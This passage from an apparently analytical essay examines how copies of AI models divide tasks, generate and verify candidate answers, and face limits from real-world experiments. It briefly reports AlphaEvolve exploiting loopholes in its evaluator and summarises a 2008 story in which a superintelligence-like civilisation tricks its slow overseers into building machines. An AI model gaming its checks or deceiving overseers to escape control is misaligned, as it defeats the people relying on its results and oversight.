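For independent estimates, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*. The correlated copies are therefore as good as a smaller number of independent ones, namely

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. A million copies would do little better, because the effective number can never exceed one divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

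Copies of a model are likely to make correlated errors because they have the same parameters and learned from the same text. Choosing tokens at random makes their answers differ, and giving them different instructions or documents can make them differ more. The correlation ρ must depend on the question. Random slips in a long calculation may be nearly independent, but if all the copies learned the same false claim in training, they will repeat it.

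Whether a vote among copies is worthwhile can depend on whether their errors are independent. If each copy has a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 copies is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If they share a misconception, all 101 can agree on the wrong answer. The port of Bun may be an example of shared error. Most of its known faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A writer and two reviewers with the same parameters could easily all overlook that difference, though human reviewers might have missed it too.

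The formula applies to averaged judgments, not to divided labour. If 1,000 copies each search a different file for bugs, they may all miss the same kind of bug, but they still search 1,000 files. The formula also doesn't apply directly when copies produce many candidates and a verifier picks out a correct one, because one success is then enough.

### Experiments on dividing a task

To divide a task among copies, a coordinator has to find parts they can do separately, assign them, and combine the results. Anthropic built its research system for questions with many separate parts. A lead agent using Claude Opus 4 planned the search and assigned parts of it to several agents using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's internal test, this team scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 working alone. For example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in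 the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that, compared with an ordinary chat, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens and a team about 15 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. The company concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

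In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. To try to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation, they gave the single agents more rounds of reasoning. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1 percent against 34.9 for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. One agent could read news about a merger while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

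On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials, and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The extra messages between agents used up computation that they needed for reasoning.

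Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was almost zero. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Better models may therefore have less use for teams on the same tasks, but they will also take on harder tasks, where they succeed less often. The evidence on software and command-line work is limited, because each combination of model and team was tested on only 20 tasks.

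*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, giving single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agents did at least as well as the teams unless something impaired their use of the context. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed the results for teams whose agents debate their answers. The single agent led by 1.2 percentage points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. Debate led only at 100 tokens, when neither side had enough tokens to finish its reasoning.

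These comparisons show whether a team is the best use of a fixed amount of computation. A company with a million copies available would instead want to know how much each additional copy improves the result or how much sooner the work finishes. A single copy can't always use more computation, because its context window fills up and it has to generate tokens one after another.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how much time agents save by working in teams. They gave teams of one to five agents programming projects with 20 parts each, such as a library of mathematical functions, and varied how many parts depended on earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. Projects with mostly independent parts gained the most, as Amdahl's law predicts,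 but even their average gain fell short of the law's limit, which for five agents is 3.6 times the speed of one when 90 percent of the work can be divided.

When the agents chose their own parts, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, started parts that depended on unfinished ones, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Choosing their own parts did let fast agents take over from slow ones, so the team lost less time waiting for its slowest member.

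The most informative later experiment used stronger models and larger teams. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 agents 200 programs to reconstruct. The agents could run each original program and read its documentation but not see its code. Teams in which a lead agent and four or five workers all used Sol, the strongest version of the model, produced better programs than a single agent did. These teams cost three to seven times as much and, in most arrangements, took longer. When the lead waited for its workers, the team took about three and a half times as long as a single agent.

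Samway and colleagues then varied the number of workers and the stage at which the lead used them. With workers from the cheapest version, Luna, two planners improved the score by 3.2 percent over a single Sol agent, and sixteen improved it by 7.1 percent. Planners explored what the original program did, so each could find something new. When workers wrote or tested code instead, teams larger than four brought no further gain. More writers split the program into more files for the lead to combine, and more testers mostly reported information the lead already had. The figure for each team size comes from a single run, so the exact gains are uncertain.

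When workers help most depends on the task. In a smaller test, the agents received an outline of the program, so much of the planning was already done, and workers helped most by writing code. In the main experiment, letting agents message each other while they worked did not improve the results of the teams of stronger models, and the Luna teams did worse. Most messages were reports to a lead that would have received the results anyway.

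Adding copies also did not make up for a weaker lead model. A team of Luna workers led by Terra, the middle version, scored 10.3 percent below a single Sol agent. This is only one comparison, and a much larger team might do better, but it is evidence against the idea that enough copies of a mediocre model can always match a better one.

### Copies compared with human organizations

Mieczkowski and colleagues open with the software engineer Frederick Brooks's remark that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, which takes time from those who already know the project, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. Copies of a model avoid much of the training, because a second copy starts with all the skills of the first, whereas a second surgeon takes as many years to train as the first did.

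A new copy still has to learn about the particular project. *SquidAgent* (2026) calls this the re-exploration cost, because each worker has to rebuild an understanding that the lead already has. Its system reduces this repeated work by starting workers from the lead's own state. A human manager can't do this and has to explain the project to each new colleague. The method works only while the lead's knowledge of the project fits in a context window, and that knowledge leaves each worker less room for its own part.

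Firms also spend a great deal managing people whose interests differ from the firm's and from each other's. Bostrom and Sotala both expected copies to have an advantage here, since copies with the same goals have no reason to compete for pay or promotion. But copies with the same goals can still duplicate work if they don't know what the others are doing. Anthropic's agents had no reason to work against each other, but when the lead agent gave vague instructions to research a shortage of computer chips, one agent investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Anthropic reduced such duplication by having the lead agent specify each agent's objective, sources and limits.

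The number of pairs of team members who may need to talk to each other grows much faster than the team itself. Five members form 10 possible pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. Sending everything through one lead reduces this to 999 connections, but the lead then has to read all the reports. If each of the 999 workers returned a 1,000-token summary, they would nearly fill a million-token context window. A larger team would need intermediate leads, like the managers in a large company, and each level would lose some detail as it condensed the reports from below.

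Merging the results also takes work, since parts that copies produce separately may not fit together. Before dividing a job, SquidAgent's planner estimates how much work merging and re-exploration will add. It uses several agents only if the longest chain of dependent steps, plus this added work, is less work than doing all the parts in order. In the port of Bun, the compiler and tests found many of the conflicts. Copies that write a legal argument or a theory together have no compiler to check it, so a person or another copy has to read all of it to find the contradictions.

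## Generating and checking many candidate answers by computer

Copies of an AI can all attempt the same problem instead of dividing it up. A verifier can then pick out an answer that works, so only one copy has to succeed. AI systems have found new mathematics and faster programs this way, but the method needs a reliable check that takes little compute and a model with a real chance of proposing a right answer.

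The full procedure is a cycle in which a model generates candidate answers, a verifier checks them, the system keeps those that pass or score best, and the model revises these into new candidates. The simplest version skips the revision and generates each candidate from scratch.

### Repeated tries at one problem

If each try has a chance *p* of being right and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right is

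1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Coverage is researchers' term for the chance that at least one of many tries is right. If each try has a 1% chance of being right, 300 independent tries will include a right answer about 95% of the time.

Over a set of real problems, coverage rises more slowly because *p* differs from one problem to the next. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest. Its average is still 1%, but after 300 tries it has solved nearly all the problems in the first half, and coverage can't rise above 50%. Copies of a model also share its misconceptions, so if it has a wrong idea of how to begin a problem, nearly every try will begin that way. Nobody can tell from a long run of failures whether the chance of success is one in ten thousand or zero.

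*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of the 300 reported software faults in SWE-bench Lite a model could fix when given many tries. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. With one sample per fault, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 samples, at least one fix passed for 56% of the faults, compared with 43% for the best single-try result at the time. Each doubling of the number of samples added only about five percentage points on average. If all the faults had been equally hard, five samples would have been enough to reach 56%.

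SWE-bench Lite is a rough measure. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of its problems had tests that gave different results for the same fix. In August 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 tasks from the larger collection behind SWE-bench Lite, and the developers judged that the tests for 61% might reject a correct fix. In 2025 Boxi Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests and found 345 submitted fixes that the original tests had wrongly accepted. More samples mean more chances for a wrong fix to pass a weak test, so part of the rise from 15.9% to 56% may not be real.

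Choosing the right sample is harder when no automatic test can check the answers. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 samples for each mathematical word problem, and for more than 95% of the problems at least one sample was correct. They tried to pick out the correct answer by majority vote and with a separate model trained to score answers, but both methods stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

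### Wrong answers that pass the check

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right, and a verifier passes every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 candidates, 100 are right, and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones pass. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted candidates, or about 9%, are right. If the system generates a million candidates, it accepts ten times as many of both, so the share that is right stays at about 9%.

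The coverage formula also applies to wrong answers. If a model can't solve a problem at all, and the verifier passes 1% of its wrong answers, a system that keeps trying until something passes has a 95% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 300 tries. On such a problem, extra computing makes the system more likely to present a wrong answer as correct instead of reporting that it failed.

A better model makes the same verifier more useful. If half the candidates are right, 99% of the accepted ones are right. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that, on two sets of programming exercises, models that did worse on a single try also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. More tries don't reduce that share, so accuracy is limited however much a user spends on computing. They concluded that a weak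 model with unlimited tries could not match a single try by a sufficiently strong one. They also found that the best number of tries could be below ten when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

A better verifier raises that ceiling. In the example with one right candidate in 1,000, adding a second check that also passes 1% of wrong answers, but errs independently of the first, would raise the share of right answers from 9% to 91%. Using a second language model as a judge would probably help less, since its mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

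Experts also miss errors, at least when they have to check work quickly. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, set ten research-level problems requiring complete proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI had experts review its model's attempts but still had to retract one of the six solutions it first claimed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

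### Why brute force runs out

If a solution takes several steps and each step has ten options, every additional step multiplies the number of candidates by ten. A search through a trillion candidates covers every possible 12-step solution, but a search a million times larger only extends this to 18 steps. A machine checking a trillion candidates per second would need about 300 billion billion years to check every possible 40-step solution.

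Improving a model's guess at each step helps far more than running a larger search. If a solution takes 44 steps and a model picks the right option half the time at each step, it would need about 50 trillion tries for a 95% chance that at least one gets every step right. A model that picks the right option 90% of the time would need about 300 tries, and one that does so 95% of the time would need about 28. The steps in real problems aren't equally difficult, but the comparison suggests why a modest improvement in a model can make a problem solvable when running a thousand times as many copies would not.

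Feedback on partial progress also makes the search faster. If a verifier could check each step separately, a 12-step solution with ten options per step would take at most 120 checks instead of a trillion. Few problems allow step-by-step checking, but many have a score that improves as a candidate answer gets closer to what people want.

In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a theoretical result about how much time exhaustive search takes. The exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns problems such as 3-SAT, where the task is to find yes-or-no values for variables that meet many conditions at once. Under the hypothesis, any general method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI says its model found an algorithm that counts all the solutions in less than exponential time, without trying every combination, Inc. Russia reports. Russell Impagliazzo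 and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, have agreed to examine the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) points out that even a correct proof need not lead to faster methods for practical tasks. Large problems can still be impossible to solve when the time needed grows more slowly than exponentially.

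### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, generates and checks candidate computer programs. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system maintains a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and the evaluator scores the results. Only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the population, and the cycle repeats.

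A system that kept only its best program could get stuck on a design that no small change improves. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to software that computes on encrypted data, describes two ways to avoid this. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately. The other, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each type, even if another type scores higher. Both counteract a single model's tendency to produce similar candidates.

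*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. These tasks suit it because a computer can run each candidate and measure the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes its use on 67 mathematical problems, such as arranging points or shapes to make some quantity as large as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers in most cases and improved on them in several. It also found loopholes in the checking. When an evaluator tested a condition only at sample points, for example, the system could produce candidates that met the condition there but broke it elsewhere.

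People have to work hard on the evaluator, the program that scores candidate answers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. The experts thus supplied some of the better guesses about where to look.

The method doesn't depend entirely on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat Google's reported results for AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmark problems, though its developers did not run AlphaEvolve themselves.

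### Parallel reasoning in commercial models

Some commercial models make several attempts at a question but show the user only one answer, and the user pays for all the attempts. Google's Deep Think mode and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both from the summer of 2025, explore several lines of reasoning at once and compare or combine them. OpenAI described GPT-5 Pro in similar terms that August.

For most questions, such a mode has no verifier, so the model has to judge its own attempts and the limits on voting apply. The companies have published little about how many attempts they run or how they choose among them, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from parallel reasoning.

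### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, whose website tracks the problems posed by Paul Erdős, helped the research organisation Epoch AI turn some of them into a test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the 68 problems that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

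Epoch designed the check to resist cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the model works in one isolated container and the checker in another. The checker has its own copy of the statement and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement from permitted assumptions.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, disproving one statement for $218 and proving another for $247. Epoch then made further, less systematic attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets, and the number of solved problems rose to five.

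| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On these five problems, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded. Epoch reports that all 172 attempts on the other problems failed. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 7%, we would expect the successes to fall on about a dozen problems, mostly once each, rather than on only five. Still, Epoch ran the model on most of the unsolved problems only two to five times, and a model with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time. More attempts might therefore solve a few of them.

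The attempts cost over $220,000 altogether, eleven times the cost of the official run (about $20,000), and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Almost all of the money went on failed attempts. The low cost of a successful attempt is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a discovery, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed.

Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain. A model might find the idea for a proof but use up its budget before it can write the proof in Lean.

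By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. OpenAI used an unnamed model and has not said enough about its methods to show how much of the gain over Epoch's five came from a better model and how much from more computing.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had already published ten results in August 2026, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten at about $2,000. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had also tried other major problems without success, so the true cost per result was higher.

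On 6 October OpenAI published a far larger set of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning on average. Two of the best-known claims, one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow that procedure. If each group answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of them.

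About 42% of the main results in the AI mathematical works OpenAI published have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The share varies by field. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven that seemed relevant to him. Only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

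OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says its internal review found the problems.

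As of late November 2026, no one had published an overall assessment of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. According to Infobae, these make up 58% of the main results, or about 216 if each group has one main result. The model produced each result in about three hours, but an expert who needed a week to check each one would take about four years to check them all.

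The writing in the AI papers makes them slower to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers had. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". Nobody has shown whether that reply was right, and a chatbot's opinion can't settle whether OpenAI published a false proof or the weaker model rejected a correct one.

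A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the accepted assumptions, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

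That search used 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The dispute matters for judging the method as well as for credit, because agents that started from the mathematicians' ideas would have had a much smaller space to search.

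### Which fields have good verifiers

A field suits this method when a check costs much less than the search and rarely passes a wrong answer.

| Work | How to check a candidate | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Run the proof checker | A formal statement that means something else |
| Mathematical constructions | Compute the required property | Gaps in the scoring rule |
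| Faster versions of existing code | Compare outputs and running times | Errors on untested inputs |
| Memory errors in software | Run a detection tool | Other kinds of fault |
| New software | Run a test suite | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Proofs in ordinary language | Expert reading | Subtle errors, especially in long proofs |
| Legal arguments, policy, philosophy | Expert judgement | Errors that reviewers share |

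Computer checking works best in formal mathematics. Programming comes next because computers can run tests quickly, though the tests may be incomplete. In much other intellectual work, only people can check the answers, and they are slow and often disagree. A model can write a thousand legal strategies in the time a lawyer reads one, but the lawyer still has to read them or trust another model's choice. Checking a claim about a drug or a new material usually requires an experiment.

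People can sometimes create a verifier where none existed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a separate collection of open problems whose answers a purpose-built program can check, even though nobody yet knows a solution. One problem is to find a curve with a particular rare property, and the program tests whatever curve a model proposes. Mathematicians have to write each problem and its program, which Epoch describes as labour-intensive. The approach also works only for questions whose answer is an object that a computer can test.

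## Hypotheses that only experiments in the world can settle

When an experiment is the only way to check an idea, even a very fast thinker has to wait for the result. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six of waiting. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the project still takes just over six years. This is Amdahl's law, with waiting as the part that faster thinking doesn't shorten. To finish much sooner, an AI system would have to do fewer experiments, run more of them at once, or make each one shorter.

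### Two essays from 2008

In May 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* that people learn far less from their observations than they could. He imagined a world where people like Einstein are one in a thousand. The stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, and the changes form a message of about four million bits. People have ten years to study it before the next one comes. They work out that the first message shows objects in a space of five dimensions. The second shows some of the objects moving, so physicists propose laws of motion, which they correct after the third. By the fifth, they can predict the next message almost exactly.

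The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and they seem to be running the humans' universe as a simulation. Half a billion years pass for the humans in three of the senders' days. In that time, the humans learn the senders' psychology, get onto their internet and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The humans in the story stand for a superintelligent AI, and the senders stand for us.

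Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. He had in mind something close to an ideal reasoner, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express, favours the simpler ones, and updates their probabilities correctly after each observation. He acknowledged that the full procedure would need infinite computing power, and that the reasoner might still think Newton's theory more likely. At the Earth's surface the two theories' predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect, so choosing between them would require better instruments.

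The story also depends on a speed ratio of about 60 billion (half a billion years in three days), whereas the fastest large models of 2026 write at most about 120 times as fast as inner speech. And the humans have more to work with than the flickering stars. They read the senders' physics papers, which report experiments already done, and they use the senders' laboratories to make the machines.

Four months later the technology writer Kevin Kelly published *Thinkism* (2008), his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quoted a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly replied that no one could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist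 yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and scientists can't make a cell's metabolism run faster to get results sooner. Kelly hoped AI would speed up discovery considerably, but he expected no instant discoveries even in the first year after it surpassed people.

Yudkowsky was writing about how much a thinker can learn from the data it has, and Kelly about how long it takes to get data it lacks. Both can be right, and whose point matters more for a particular problem depends on whether existing data contain the solution. Existing data contained Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, although confirming it still took a trial. But no existing data can show whether a new drug causes harm after ten years, since nobody has taken it for that long.

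### How many tests it takes

Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, because one more bit of information can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A yes-or-no test yields at most one bit, so if a million hypotheses are equally likely, the best possible test leaves 500,000, the next leaves 250,000, and 20 tests leave one. Picking one of *N* hypotheses takes log₂ *N* such tests, no matter how fast the thinker is.

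The number changes a great deal with the kind of test:

| Kind of test | Tests needed to pick one hypothesis from a million |
|---|---|
| Checks one hypothesis at a time | about 500,000 on average |
| Yes or no, with a tenth of the hypotheses on one side | about 43 on average, at best |
| Yes or no, splitting the hypotheses evenly | 20 |
| 1,000 equally likely results | 2 |
| Even split, but wrong 10% of the time | about 38 on average, at best |
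| Even split, but wrong 25% of the time | about 106 on average, at best |

A good reasoner can therefore avoid a huge number of experiments by finding tests that split the hypotheses evenly or measurements with many possible results. It can also consider many more hypotheses with few extra experiments, since a list a thousand times longer needs only ten more even splits. This is the strongest support for Yudkowsky's side, but it assumes that suitable tests exist. A chemist usually can't design one reaction whose result rules out half of all possible catalysts.

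Running tests at the same time saves time but doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose every hypothesis has a label of 20 binary digits, and each test reveals one digit of the correct hypothesis's label. No test depends on another, so if each takes a month, a laboratory with enough equipment can finish all 20 in one month instead of 20. Experiments can't run at the same time when the result of one determines what the next can be, as when a chemist needs the product of one reaction to start another.

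Better initial guesses also reduce the number of tests needed. If a scientist gives one of the million hypotheses a 50% chance of being true, testing it first settles the question half the time, and the average number of tests falls from 20 to about 11.

Noise raises the number. A test that is wrong a fraction *e* of the time yields at most

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits, which is about half a bit at an error rate of 10% and nothing at 50%. The simplest remedy is repetition. With 10% errors, running each of the 20 tests seven times and taking the majority result gives about a 95% chance of ending with the right hypothesis, at a cost of 140 tests. A cleverer scheme could need far fewer, but not fewer than the table's 38 on average if it is to be reliable. As with votes among copies of a model, these figures assume independent errors, so repetition doesn't help if a contaminated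 ingredient spoils every repeat.

The uncertainty of an experiment's average result falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many repeats. This is one reason trials of weak drugs need so many patients.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), tried to estimate how much science would speed up. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and used to work in biology, imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asked what would limit such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", much as an air force with plenty of pilots may run short of planes. He listed five factors:

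- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at fixed rates, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose among them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that extra intelligence hardly improves predictions.
- People impose constraints, such as rules for clinical trials, or are slow to change their habits.
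- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors can fit on a chip.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI most at first. Over time, AI could find ways around many of them, for example by inventing a test on cells in a dish to replace one on live animals.

He guesses that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, about a tenfold speed-up. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries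 don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that a shortage of ideas can delay science for decades. The point about repeated success is weaker, because a scientist who makes one major discovery also attracts money, staff and equipment for the next. Hindsight may also make old discoveries look easier than they were.

Faster thinking alone can't produce Amodei's tenfold speed-up if biology resembles the ten-year project above. To finish that project in one year, the AI would have to cut the waiting from six years to less than one. Amodei expects better tools and fewer failed attempts to shorten the waits, and he expects more projects to run at once. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the average rate is at least as high in the first case. The reason is that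 some work needs several rounds of experiments and new equipment, however many other projects run in parallel, and there is time for these in a decade but perhaps not in a single year.

Clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the benefit was large. If AI finds stronger drugs, trials can be smaller, since an effect twice as large takes about a quarter as many patients to detect. Trials would still have to run for years to detect harms that take years to appear.

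Many biologists are more sceptical. Amodei says their usual objection is that AI can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. He answers that they are picturing a tool for analysis, whereas he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds automated laboratories, doubts that biology will ever stop needing laboratory experiments (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). She said this view is controversial among scientists online. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University has written in *Science* about algorithms that propose new materials faster than laboratories can test them. He suggests connecting laboratories so that they can learn from one another's results and repeat fewer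 experiments.

### Laboratories where a model chooses the experiments

The largest experiment of this kind so far had GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. Biologists do this by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up cells and dozens of other ingredients. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the model designed plates of 78 mixtures with four repeats of each, robots at Ginkgo prepared and measured them, and the results went back to the model. Six rounds over six months tested 29,527 mixtures. The best made a standard glowing protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

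The model took about an hour per round to analyse the results and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. That makes about six hours in six months, so an infinitely fast model would have saved less than a day. The chemistry doesn't explain most of the delay either. The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, or five days over six rounds if all the plates in a round incubated together. Even if the plates went through in several batches, much of the remaining time must have gone on other things. Staff made new stocks of ingredients, bought chemicals the model had suggested, and improved the DNA and cell material, while plates sometimes sat in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy. Better organisation can shorten such delays, and the last three rounds took two months, half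 as long as the first three.

Noise was a serious problem at first. Repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, as the model's notes recorded. Ginkgo's staff changed several ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. With four repeats, the uncertainty of each average therefore fell from about 20% to 8.5%. Without the changes, the laboratory would have needed about 22 repeats of every mixture to get the same precision.

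Designs were hard to judge in advance. In the first three rounds, another language model, playing the head of a laboratory, scored each proposed plate. Some of the best mixtures came from plates with high scores and others from plates with low scores, and costs also fell in later rounds, when no plates were scored. These results give little reason to think that a model's judgement can replace the experiment, though they don't show that scoring was useless.

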